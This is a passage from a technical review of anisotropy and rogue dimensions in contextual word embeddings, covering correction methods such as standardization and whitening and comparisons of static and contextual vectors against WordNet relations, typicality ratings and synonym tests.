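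In layer 11 of BERT, one of the 768 coordinates accounts for more than 95% of the variation in the cosines, so ranking pairs of tokens by cosine in that layer in effect ranks them by that coordinate alone. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084.

In layer 2 of GPT-2, the top coordinate has a large mean but varies little. It contributes almost a third of the mean cosine, yet removing it hardly changes which pairs are similar.

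The static embeddings had neither problem. Their mean cosines were 0.10 and 0.13, no coordinate contributed more than 10.5% of the mean, and removing the top coordinate barely changed the cosines (r² = 0.998 for word2vec and 0.987 for GloVe). A plain cosine comparison with WordNet is therefore biased towards word2vec and GloVe, because their cosines depend on the whole vector.

The researchers also removed three and five coordinates at a time. The published results for both are identical in every layer of every contextual model, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The results still show that GPT-2's final layer has more than one rogue dimension, since r² falls from 0.819 to 0.232.

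Rogue dimensions mostly reflect things other than word meaning. In all four models, the coordinate with the highest variance had distinctive values for full stops, the first token of the input, or both. The huge first-position activations that make vectors for isolated words unreliable in some decoders are an extreme case of this.

### What happens when the model loses a rogue dimension

If a model relied on its rogue dimensions as heavily as the cosine does, the cosine would at least be a fair summary of the model. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this in the last four layers by setting one coordinate at a time to zero. They then measured how much the predicted probabilities changed:

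I(i) = average of KL(P ‖ Pᵢ)

P is the model's normal probability distribution over tokens, and Pᵢ is its distribution when coordinate i is set to zero. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the dimensions that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between dimensions' share of the cosine and their effect on predictions was smaller. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

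Other evidence suggests that models do use these coordinates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports that Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that removing outlier dimensions harms BERT. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) explains one way these coordinates could matter. Each block of a transformer first divides its input by a measure of the vector's size. A very large coordinate largely determines that size, so a small relative change in it rescales all the others. Such a coordinate could therefore be important for processing while containing almost no information about whether a word refers to a bird or a tree.

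### Measurements on current models

The problem persists in newer models, but its form varies. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 decoders with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. In the layers they focused on, the mean cosine of random pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. Two principal components cover 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, both from 2025. OPT-6.7B, an older model with the same mean cosine of 0.99, needs 3,477.

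Centering should therefore help much more in OPT than in Qwen3, where two directions would still dominate after the mean is subtracted. First-position tokens may cause part of this concentration, since a few vectors with very large values can account for most of the variance in a sample. The concentration may be weaker in word vectors taken from later positions.

Parupudi measured both properties in 19 models, using vectors for whole sentences. The table shows eight of them.

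| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.753 | 14.1% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large, a text-embedding model, has a higher mean cosine than Qwen2.5-7B but almost no concentration of variance. Someone who looked only at mean cosine would wrongly conclude that E5-large has the worse distortion. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports IsoScore alongside mean cosine for a similar reason. IsoScore measures how evenly vectors use all directions, and adding the same offset to every vector does not change it.

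GPT-2's 41% is unusual. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and that the top five together account for about 19%. These shares are still far above the 0.02% that each coordinate would have if 4,096 coordinates contributed equally.

Mean cosines also depend on which vectors a researcher samples. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found mean cosines of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but 0.8 for Pythia. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found means above 0.90 for unrelated questions in several Qwen models, well above Parupudi's figures for two models of that family. Cosines also vary by layer. In *Learning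 to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the cosines between words in Llama models rose sharply in the second layer and then fell. Published figures for a model are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the mean cosine of the word-level vectors being compared.

### What context averaging removes and what it leaves

Averaging over sentences increases anisotropy, as measured by the mean cosine. Suppose an activation is the sum of an offset m that all words share, a part w specific to the word, and a part e that depends on the sentence. Averaging over n sentences shrinks only e, dividing its squared length by n.

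Let the squared lengths be 5 for m, 1 for w and 4 for e, and let the word parts of two unrelated words be at right angles. Their expected cosine is roughly

5 / (5 + 1 + 4/n)

The cosine between two unrelated words is 0.50 for single occurrences and 0.82 for averages over 50 sentences. Averaging still helps, because the cosine between two related words whose word parts have an inner product of 0.5 rises from 0.55 to 0.90, so the gap between related and unrelated pairs widens from 0.05 to 0.08.

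Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived the same effect for averages over the tokens of a text. They confirmed it with meaningless random vectors that shared an offset. Averages over more of these vectors had higher cosines. In four code models, differences in length alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in how close other programming languages appeared to be to Python. The same bias makes rare words look too dissimilar in Bommasani and colleagues' averages. Averaging over the same number of sentences for every word prevents this.

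Averaging is more effective against rogue dimensions that vary with position or punctuation. If such a coordinate has a standard deviation of 40 across a word's occurrences, its average over 100 independent sentences has a standard deviation of 4. The r² of 0.046 for BERT comes from single tokens, so it probably overstates the damage to averaged vectors.

Standardizing with the wrong statistics can undo this benefit. If the coordinate in the last example contains no information about words, all its variation comes from the sentences. Dividing the averages by the standard deviation of single activations, 40, leaves this noise with a spread of 0.1, which is almost harmless, but dividing them by their own standard deviation, 4, gives the noise a spread of 1, as large as that of any informative coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel compute their statistics over the tokens of a corpus, which is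 the safer choice here.

### Five corrections and their risks

Centering subtracts the mean vector m from every vector x:

x′ = x − m

Centering removes a shared offset but does not reduce variance. If the third coordinates of *dog*, *cat* and *oak* were 14, 6 and 14, and the subtracted mean were 10, the centered values would be 4, −4 and 4. The cosine would then be 0.94 for *dog*–*oak* and −0.89 for *dog*–*cat*. Centering also makes the result depend on the word list. If *organism* lies close to the average of all the plants and animals on the list, its centered vector is very short, and small errors can turn it in almost any direction.

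Ethayarajh and *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* instead subtract the average cosine between random pairs from each measured cosine. This makes layers or models easier to compare, but it can't improve a rank correlation with WordNet within one layer because it lowers every pair's cosine by the same amount.

Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation sᵢ:

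zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Standardization gives every coordinate the same variance, so a rogue dimension has no more weight in the cosine than any of the other 767, but coordinates that contain mostly noise also get equal weight. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) found that standardization reduced performance in RoBERTa's last two layers. They suspect that standardization amplified noise because the variance in those layers was very low.

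Cosines can also become hard to tell apart. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that once standardization has removed the offset, cosines in high dimensions concentrate near zero. For random vectors with d independent coordinates, the standard deviation of the cosine is about 1/√d, or 0.036 for 768 coordinates and 0.016 for 4,096. A narrow range doesn't change the ranking by itself, but it allows small measurement errors to reverse the order of many pairs.

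Mu and Viswanath's "all-but-the-top" method centers the vectors and removes their strongest k principal components:

x′ = (x − m) − Σ [uⱼ · (x − m)] uⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, k

The uⱼ are the unit-length principal directions. Mu and Viswanath suggest setting k to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, or seven for BERT. Unlike standardization, this method can remove a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates, but it also deletes whatever else lies along that direction. Sajjad and colleagues print a version that projects x instead of x − m, which, taken literally, would put a constant offset back along the removed directions.

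Whitening gives all directions equal variance and removes the correlations between coordinates. If the covariance matrix is UΛUᵀ, with the principal directions in U and their variances in Λ, then

x′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − m)

Whitening makes the weakest directions count as much as the strongest, so it can amplify noise more than standardization does. It also needs far more vectors than coordinates. If a researcher whitens *dog*, *cat* and *oak* in two dimensions using their own mean and covariance, the three vectors form an equilateral triangle, whatever their original positions. Similarly, 769 words with 768 coordinates would normally all end up equally far apart. The covariance should therefore come from a large sample of tokens, and a list of a thousand nouns is much too short.

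Rank-based similarity replaces a vector's coordinates with their ranks and correlates the ranks of two vectors:

sim(u, v) = Pearson correlation of rank(u) and rank(v)

Here the ranks are of the coordinates within each vector, unlike in the comparison with WordNet, which ranks word pairs. A rogue dimension that ranks first in both vectors adds only about 0.004 to the correlation when there are 768 coordinates. The method needs no corpus statistics, but it discards the sizes of the values. It also doesn't remove smaller offsets, so if most coordinates have their own typical values, the vectors of unrelated words will still have similar rankings.

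These corrections decide how to reweight the coordinates without looking at WordNet. A trained probe, by contrast, learns its own metric from examples.

### Similarity ratings before and after correction

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether corrected cosines fit human ratings better. They followed Bommasani and colleagues' averaging method, with 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences per word, and used 4,577 pairs from the same four collections of ratings. For each layer, they plotted the average ρ over the four collections.

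Standardization worked best overall, improving the fit with human ratings in every model and layer except the early layers of BERT. Before correction, the final layers often matched the ratings poorly, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that these layers specialize in predicting tokens. After standardization, the later layers did as well as the middle ones or better, so they still contained information about word meaning that raw cosine similarity didn't reflect.

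Centering alone helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have exceptionally high variance. Removing seven principal components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Using ranks improved the fit in every layer, though often less than standardization did.

Sajjad and colleagues obtained broadly similar results with seven collections of similarity ratings and three analogy tests, using 50 to 200 sentences per word. Standardization and the removal of top components worked best together, especially in the higher layers. Scaling each activation to length 1 before averaging changed almost nothing.

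Parupudi's experiment shows when a correction is worthwhile, although it compared sentences, not words. In the nine models where one coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance, a rank-based measure raised the average correlation with the correct answers by 0.053 over cosine. In the other ten models, it made no difference. The gain from the best alternative measure correlated more strongly with the top coordinate's share of the variance (0.95) than with the mean cosine (0.69), though GPT-2 strongly influenced the 0.95 figure.

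Removing the ten strongest principal directions raised cosine's average score in the nine models from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions hardly reduced the advantage of the alternative measures, so the gain did not come merely from using fewer dimensions. In the other ten models, removing the strongest directions lowered the score by 0.014, evidently because those directions contained useful information.

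### When a correction removes the taxonomy

In a comparison with WordNet, the direction with the largest variance may correspond to the top split in the hierarchy. For example, if four words have the vectors *flower* = (2, 1, 0), *tree* = (2, −1, 0), *bird* = (−2, 0, 1) and *fish* = (−2, 0, −1), the first coordinate separates plants from animals and has by far the largest variance.

| Treatment | flower–tree and bird–fish | Each plant with each animal |
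|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | −0.80 |
| Strongest direction removed | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Standardized or whitened | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The original vectors match the taxonomy perfectly. Removing the first direction makes *flower* closer to *fish* than to *tree*. Standardization and whitening give the same result here because the coordinates are uncorrelated, and either one makes all six cosines equal.

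This example is deliberately severe. A real model represents the difference between plants and animals in many coordinates, and standardization leaves the pattern across them in place, so it usually does less harm. Removing top components or whitening is riskier because both act on the directions along which words differ most. If the word list covers a few broad categories, those directions are quite likely to be the ones that separate the categories.

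Holmström and colleagues found that the directions with the most variance can also carry almost no information. They trained classifiers to identify which of ten languages a token came from. In the layers where two components accounted for 98% of the variance, a classifier trained on only those components did no better than chance, while one trained on the remaining components was right 96% to 99% of the time. This suggests that removing the two components from those models does little harm to language identification, but similar evidence for WordNet categories would be more relevant to taxonomic comparisons.

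A careful researcher would choose the correction before looking at the correlation with WordNet and report both the raw and corrected results. If standardization raises ρ but removing a few more components lowers it again, those components probably contain part of the hierarchy.

### Where anisotropy comes from

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a property of the whole space, of a few coordinates, or of the self-attention step in each layer. Ethayarajh favoured the first view. He found high mean cosines in almost all layers of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, with higher values in the contextual layers than in the input layer, and concluded that anisotropy is inherent in making representations depend on context, or at least a by-product of it.

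Timkey and van Schijndel object that the cone lies along a few axes. When they removed the five dimensions that contributed most to the mean cosine in each layer, the mean was 0.25 or lower in every model. This is strong evidence for the four models they tested, though a mean of 0.25 would still indicate some anisotropy. OPT has a very high mean cosine but widely spread variance, which shows that one description need not fit every model.

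A related explanation is that training repeatedly pushes the vectors of rare tokens in one direction, which makes all representations drift in a common direction. Godey and colleagues attribute this argument to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean made the vectors almost isotropic.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, doubt that rare tokens fully explain anisotropy. Models that read characters or bytes have no rare word pieces in their input, yet every one they tested was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Most of the speech and image transformers they tested were too. Most image models that used convolution instead of a transformer were nearly isotropic.

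Godey and colleagues then examined a single transformer block with random weights. Its outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine than its inputs. When they added a growing common offset to the inputs, attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. In checkpoints saved while a BERT model was training, the vectors whose inner products determine attention drifted along a common axis as attention sharpened. They infer that training favours sharp attention, which may produce the drift.

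The word "inherent" in their title is too strong for their data. One image transformer, MiT, was isotropic, and another, ViT, had low mean cosines throughout. ResNet-50, a convolutional network without self-attention, was anisotropic in its earlier layers. The training evidence comes from one BERT model and shows that drift and sharp attention develop together, but not that one causes the other.

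*A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) found mostly positive cosines among the input vectors of almost all the models it examined, although these vectors have not yet passed through any attention layer. Attention could still have shaped them indirectly, because training adjusts the input vectors and the attention layers together.

Holmström and colleagues also mention that Adam, the algorithm most developers use to train models, may contribute to anisotropy. They propose experiments with Coupled Adam, a variant that suppresses anisotropy, to see how this changes the models. In their own data, the two model families that transferred skills best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy does not appear to hurt the models even though it distorts cosine distances.

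## Direct comparisons with WordNet and category judgements, without training

Corrections such as standardization can bring cosines closer to human similarity ratings, but agreement with ratings doesn't show that vectors follow a taxonomy. Several researchers have compared vectors directly with WordNet's relations, or with people's judgements of how typical something is of its category, without training anything on either. They mostly used raw cosines, so anisotropy and rogue dimensions may have affected their results for contextual models.

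### WordNet relations among a noun's neighbours

Ferret (2021), in *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models*, first compared nouns without reducing them to word-level vectors. He read the activation of *disaster* in a sentence about the tsunami disaster of 1946, then replaced the word with *catastrophe* (a synonym) or *misfortune* (a hypernym) and read the activation again. In layer 1 of ELMo, the cosine with *disaster* was 0.89 for *catastrophe* and 0.55 for *misfortune*. Because all the candidates appear in the same sentence, the shared context doesn't favor any of them.

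The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which annotators marked each word's WordNet synset, so Ferret knew which sense was meant. He used 5,241 nouns in 41,079 sentences. The candidates for each noun were up to 30 words with a direct WordNet relation to that sense, plus the ten nearest nouns in a skip-gram model that were not already on the list. The table shows the percentage of times a candidate of each kind had the highest cosine.

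| Candidate | Path distance | Average number | Random order | ELMo, input layer | ELMo, layer 2 | BERT, layer 1 | BERT, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 30.9 | 26.9 | 33.5 | 36.7 |
| Hypernym | 1 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Hyponym (more specific word) | 1 | 5.9 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| Co-hyponym | 2 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 6.7 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
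| Other skip-gram neighbour | | 10 | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 |

In layer 8 of BERT, synonyms came first about seven times as often as they would in a random order, hypernyms 1.6 times as often, hyponyms 0.8 times and co-hyponyms 0.3 times. This roughly follows path distance, but only one candidate can come first, so the high rate for synonyms lowers the rates for the other groups. The table also gives little information about the order below first place.

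Ferret found that the winning skip-gram neighbours included synonyms missing from WordNet, such as *capability* for *ability*, and antonyms, such as *inaction* for *action*, so the last row is not a count of errors. It also doesn't measure how well skip-gram would have done, because he chose these words for being close in skip-gram and excluded the WordNet relations.

ELMo does allow a comparison with static vectors, since its input layer gives a word the same vector in every sentence. That layer ranked synonyms first more often than the contextual layers did. Skip-gram neighbours also came first less often in layer 2, while the share for all four WordNet relations together rose from 53.3% to 57.5%. Ferret suggests that context favours relatedness over similarity, but in ELMo it seems to have shifted the ranking from synonyms to other taxonomic relatives, not to loosely associated words.

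His second experiment used word-level vectors. For each noun, he took skip-gram's ten nearest neighbours and reordered them by their cosines in ELMo or BERT. The vectors were averages over ten random sentences, and any sense of the noun could count towards a WordNet relation. These are the percentages of nouns for which the first neighbour had each relation:

| Relation | Skip-gram | ELMo, layer 1 | BERT, layer 8 | BERT, layer 12 |
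|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 18.6 | 23.0 | 21.4 | 21.9 |
| Hypernym | 6.9 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Hyponym | 11.8 | 14.2 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Co-hyponym | 27.9 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Both contextual models ranked synonyms and co-hyponyms higher. For the other two relations, each model improved one and made the other slightly worse. But skip-gram had already selected every candidate from 20,813 nouns, so the contextual columns give results for skip-gram and a contextual model combined. BERT might find worse neighbours than skip-gram if it had to search the whole vocabulary.

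The number of sentences hardly mattered. On a larger list of 10,302 nouns, with 15 neighbours to reorder, ELMo put a WordNet relative first for 41.2% of nouns when using five sentences and 41.6% when using fifteen. Word frequency mattered much more. Reordering raised the share from 41.6% to 50.8% for common nouns, but only from 30.0% to 32.8% for rare ones. Ferret attributes the larger gain to common words having more senses. He also suspects that BERT did worse than ELMo because its tokenizer split about half of the words into pieces, but he did not test this.

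### Good and bad examples of a category

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, a difference psychologists call typicality. Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, tested whether the cosine between the vectors for a category word and a member's name predicts typicality ratings. They used ratings collected by Rosch in the United States in 1975 and by Morrow and Duffy from younger and older adults in Britain in 2005. For each of ten or eleven categories, they computed Spearman's ρ between the ratings and the cosines, then averaged over categories.

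The contextual model was the 12-layer BERT, run on sentences from Wikipedia. One version averaged all of a word's activations. The other clustered them fifteen times, into one cluster, then two, and so on up to fifteen, and kept all 120 cluster centres for each word. It measured the similarity of two words as the highest cosine between any centre of one and any centre of the other.

| Method | British, younger | British, older | American |
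|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.323 | 0.296 | 0.059 |
| word2vec | 0.260 | 0.296 | 0.338 |
| BERT, averaged (layer 1) | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.298 |
| BERT, clustered (layer 10) | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.386 |
| WordNet path, average over senses | 0.114 | 0.045 | 0.266 |
| WordNet path, closest senses | 0.213 | 0.136 | 0.295 |
| WordNet with word frequencies, average over senses | 0.152 | 0.128 | 0.318 |
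| WordNet with word frequencies, closest senses | 0.467 | 0.456 | 0.448 |

Averaged BERT vectors clearly beat word2vec on the British ratings but lost to it on the American ones. Word frequency may explain part of this difference, because it predicts the British ratings fairly well and the American ones hardly at all. If cosines in BERT's first layer partly reflect how common a word is, that would help BERT mainly on the British ratings. Renner and colleagues point to a difference in how the ratings were collected. The British participants rated pairs of words, while the Americans rated sentences of the form "A robin is a bird".

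Clustering improved BERT on all three sets, which suggests that mixed senses had hurt the averages. But the best layer also changed from 1 to 10, which confounds the comparison. Of the eight category words with at least two senses, six gained more than the average category from clustering, and *tools*, with eight senses, gained the most. The researchers found no clear trend with the number of senses the category members had. The WordNet rows are stronger evidence for separating senses, because choosing the closest senses instead of averaging over all of them raised every score with nothing else changed.

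WordNet's path distances predict typicality badly, even when measured between the closest senses. Many members of a category are the same number of links below it, so path distance can't rank them. A vector method that perfectly matched typicality would have to disagree with path distance, so BERT's higher scores for predicting typicality are not evidence that it matches the taxonomy better.

The study also contains a direct correlation between untrained cosines and a WordNet measure. Within the British categories, the rankings from clustered BERT vectors correlated with those from the frequency-based WordNet measure at between 0.27 (tools) and 0.57 (clothes), with a mean of 0.42. That measure is Lin similarity:

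Lin(a, b) = 2 · IC(h) / [IC(a) + IC(b)], where IC(x) = −log P(x)

P(x) is the probability of meeting synset x or anything below it in text, and h is the most specific hypernym that a and b share. If a member e lies below its category c in WordNet, then h is c itself, so

Lin(c, e) = 2 · IC(c) / [IC(c) + IC(e)]

IC(c) is the same for every member, so only IC(e) affects the ranking. If *bird* has an IC of 6, a common bird with an IC of 10 scores 0.75 and a rare one with an IC of 14 scores 0.60, however many links separate them from *bird*. So the mean correlation of 0.42 could arise largely because both methods rank common words higher. Lin similarity must still gain something from the hierarchy, since it reaches 0.448 on the American ratings, where word frequency alone reaches 0.059. The hierarchy likely helps in part by lowering the scores of words that WordNet does not place under the category,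 since they share only a more general hypernym with it.

### Synonyms in different sentences

Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, tested 57 words with unrelated senses, such as *coach* (a bus or a trainer), in Galician, Portuguese, Spanish and English. Each test item has three words, each in a sentence. Words a and b have the same sense, and c has a different one. An item counts as correct only if cos(a, b) is higher than both cos(a, c) and cos(b, c). Vectors with no relevant information would get about a third of the items correct.

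The static vectors came from fastText, which did slightly better than word2vec and GloVe in early trials. For BERT, Garcia combined the last four layers at the word's position and averaged the pieces of split words. He also tried adding context to fastText, either by averaging the whole sentence or by adding the vectors of grammatically linked words. The English results, with the better of those two methods in the last column, were:

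| Test | Example (a, b, c) | BERT | fastText | fastText with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word with two senses | *coach* (bus), *coach* (bus), *coach* (trainer) | 0.981 | 0.308 | 0.596 |
| Synonyms of two senses | *coach* (bus), *bus*, *trainer* | 0.810 | 0.552 | 0.690 |
| Synonym against the same spelling | *coach* (bus), *bus*, *coach* (trainer) | 0.758 | 0.033 | 0.505 |
| Synonym against another word in the same sentence | *coach* (trainer), *trainer*, *president* | 0.441 | 0.574 | 0.176 |

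BERT outperformed fastText by a wide margin on the first three tests. The first and third require different vectors for the same spelling, which a static embedding like fastText can't provide. The second is a fairer comparison because all three spellings differ, and BERT still did better on it in English.

The last test reverses the order, in English and in other languages. Across the four languages, fastText was right on 184 of 303 items and BERT on 128. The use of a late layer does not fully explain BERT's lower score, since Garcia also tested each layer separately and static vectors still did better in most cases.

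*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this result as showing that BERT does not reliably capture synonymy, possibly because it relies heavily on context. The paper illustrates the test with *coach*, *bus* and *bicycle* in the same sentence. But the test requires the odd word to share its sentence with only one of the synonyms. The other synonym is in a different sentence, which puts a contextual model at a disadvantage that has little to do with synonymy.

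The earlier example shows why. An activation's squared length was 5 from a shared offset, 1 from the word and 4 from the sentence, and two related words in different sentences had a cosine of 0.55. Two unrelated words in the same sentence would have a cosine of (5 + 4)/10 = 0.90, because they also share the sentence part. Averaging each word over its own 50 sentences restores the right order, with 0.90 for the related words and 0.82 for the unrelated ones. The synonym test is therefore a good reason to avoid using one sentence per word, but not to avoid averaging over contexts.

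### Near neighbours and distances across the tree

Ferret, Renner and colleagues, and Garcia do not report a correlation between cosine and path distance over a list of noun pairs. Their results can't substitute for one, because they concern words that are close together in the taxonomy. In Ferret's second experiment, the four WordNet relations supplied about 76 words per noun, while the vocabulary contained 20,813. A correlation over all pairs would depend almost entirely on words outside those relations.

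Imagine a list of 1,000 nouns that consists of 100 groups of ten co-hyponyms. Only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.9%, fall within a group. Suppose that the vectors place every noun nearest to its nine co-hyponyms but arrange the groups at random. Every nearest neighbour is then correct. If p is the share of pairs within groups and the order is otherwise random, Spearman's ρ is approximately

ρ ≈ 3p(1 − p) = 3 × 0.009 × 0.991 ≈ 0.03

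Suppose instead that half of the nouns are animals and half are tools, and that the vectors separate the two halves but arrange the nouns within each half at random. If every animal–tool pair is further apart in the tree than any pair within a half, p is about 0.5 and ρ is at least about 0.75, but a noun's nearest neighbour is a co-hyponym less than 2% of the time. A high correlation with path distance and a high score on a neighbour test are evidence of different things, so a study of taxonomic geometry should report both.

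### Likely causes of static wins

The cases in which static vectors win have several different causes. The table sorts them by the most likely one and adds results from other tests of word meaning. A cause counts as tested only if someone changed it and measured what happened.

| Comparison | Static | Contextual | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, GPT-2 with the word alone | 0.442 | 0.05 | Isolated input | Tested in part: a start marker raised GPT-2 to 0.25 |
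| Analogies, LLaMA2-7B with the word alone | 0.348 | 0.145 | Isolated input and final layer | Inferred: the study used only this combination |
| Synonym ranked first, ELMo | 30.9% | 26.9% | Later layer | Tested: same model and sentences |
| RG65, GPT-2 averages | 0.679 | 0.516 | Uncorrected cosine | Inferred: standardization helps GPT-2 on average, but there is no corrected score for RG65 alone |
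| RG65, BERT-12 with about 5 sentences per word | 0.679 | 0.517 | Too few contexts | Tested: 0.698 with about 50 sentences |
| Synonym items in four languages, BERT | 61% | 42% | One context per word | Inferred: the test did not include averages |
| American typicality ratings, averaged BERT | 0.338 | 0.298 | Mixed senses | Tested in part: 0.386 with clusters, but in another layer |

Benchmarks that reward relatedness between words can also favour static vectors. Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, tested whether word vectors capture which rooms objects belong in, which parts they have and which actions involve them. They put words into templates such as "This is a [word]" and took the maximum over the vectors of a word's pieces. Static models did almost as well as contextual ones, and sometimes better. The words "toothbrush" and "bathroom" often occur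 in the same texts, so co-occurrence provides much of the information this test requires, but the two words are far apart in an is-a hierarchy.

That explanation is an inference, because Henlein and Mehler did not test the same vectors on a taxonomic benchmark. Their use of the maximum could also have lowered the contextual models' scores, as Bommasani and colleagues found that the mean worked better. Ranjan's results give the explanation some independent support, since his text-embedding models outperformed static methods more clearly on similarity than on relatedness.

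Whether BERT beats static vectors also depends on how good the static vectors are. On RG65, BERT-24's best score of 0.777 beats Bommasani and colleagues' ready-made word2vec vectors (0.679) but not Gupta and Jaggi's tuned skip-gram vectors (0.826). On SimLex-999, the tuned vectors did no better than the ready-made ones, so BERT keeps its advantage there.

### Likely causes of contextual wins

Contextual vectors win at least as often, and researchers have tested some of the reasons.

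| Comparison | Static | Contextual | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999, BERT-24 with about 500 sentences per word | 0.442 | 0.524 | Benchmark rewards similarity over relatedness | Inferred: the smaller BERT leads even with about 5 sentences |
| WordNet supersenses, masked BERT-large averages | 53.2 | 66.5 | Masking hides the word's spelling | Tested: 45.6 without masking |
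| Co-hyponym ranked first, BERT layer 8 | 27.9% | 31.3% | BERT adds to skip-gram's selection | Inferred: BERT did not search the full vocabulary |
| British typicality ratings (younger adults), averaged BERT | 0.260 | 0.428 | Cosines reflect word frequency | Inferred: the advantage disappears on the American ratings |
| American typicality ratings, clustered BERT | 0.338 | 0.386 | Separate senses | Tested in part: 0.298 without clusters, but in another layer |
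| Synonyms of two senses in English, BERT | 0.552 | 0.810 | The sentence selects the sense | Tested in part: adding context raised fastText to 0.690 |
| SimLex-999, best text-embedding model | 0.48 | 0.692 | Training for embeddings and a suitable prompt | Prompt tested, training inferred |

The supersense result is the strongest of these for comparison with a taxonomy, because its categories come from WordNet and the experiment shows what produced the gain. However, it relied on a trained classifier instead of raw cosines. The co-hyponym result uses raw cosines and WordNet relations, but the gain is small and depends on skip-gram.

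The better results on single occurrences matter mainly to a researcher who can give each synset its own vector. Averaging over all of a word's sentences removes most of this advantage.

Many of the contextual scores are also for the best of several layers, which inflates them by an unknown amount. To remove selection bias from both columns, one could choose the layer, the correction and the static model's settings on half of the nouns and compute the scores on the other half.

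## Trained probes for WordNet relations and distances

A trained probe learns from WordNet examples which combinations of coordinates matter, while the vectors themselves stay fixed. It can therefore find taxonomic information that cosine similarity misses. But it may also learn the taxonomy itself from the training examples, and in that case it would do nearly as well with vectors that contained little taxonomic information.

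### A distance learned from examples

The linear distance probe comes from research on grammar. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains the idea: after the right linear transformation of ELMo's or BERT's activations, connecting each word to its nearest neighbour roughly reproduces the sentence's parse tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, applied the method to WordNet as well. For two words with vectors u and v, the probe computes

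d(u, v) = ‖B(u − v)‖²

Training adjusts the matrix B to minimize the average absolute difference between d and path distance. A related depth probe fits ‖Bu‖² to the number of links between a word and the root.

The length is squared because squared lengths can reproduce any tree exactly. Suppose *organism* is at the origin and each of the six links in the small tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Going from *flower* to *fish* then takes four steps, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the path distance. But an exact fit needs one dimension per link. A tree of 10,000 synsets would need 9,999 dimensions, more than twice the 4,096 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, so a linear probe can only approximate WordNet as a whole.

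This kind of probe can correct both distortions that rogue dimensions cause. An offset that all words share cancels in u − v, so large means don't affect the distance, and B can shrink a coordinate with a large variance. In the earlier example, *dog*, *cat* and *oak* had third coordinates of 10, 2 and 10. Without B, the squared distance is 64.4 for *dog*–*cat* and 2 for *dog*–*oak*. If B removes the third coordinate, *dog*–*cat* drops to 0.4 and *dog*–*oak* stays at 2.

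Word2vec and GloVe have no strong rogue dimensions, so a learned metric should help contextual vectors more than static ones. A probe may therefore rank static and contextual vectors differently than cosine similarity does. This is an inference, because none of the studies below uses both a probe and cosine similarity to score the same static and contextual vectors.

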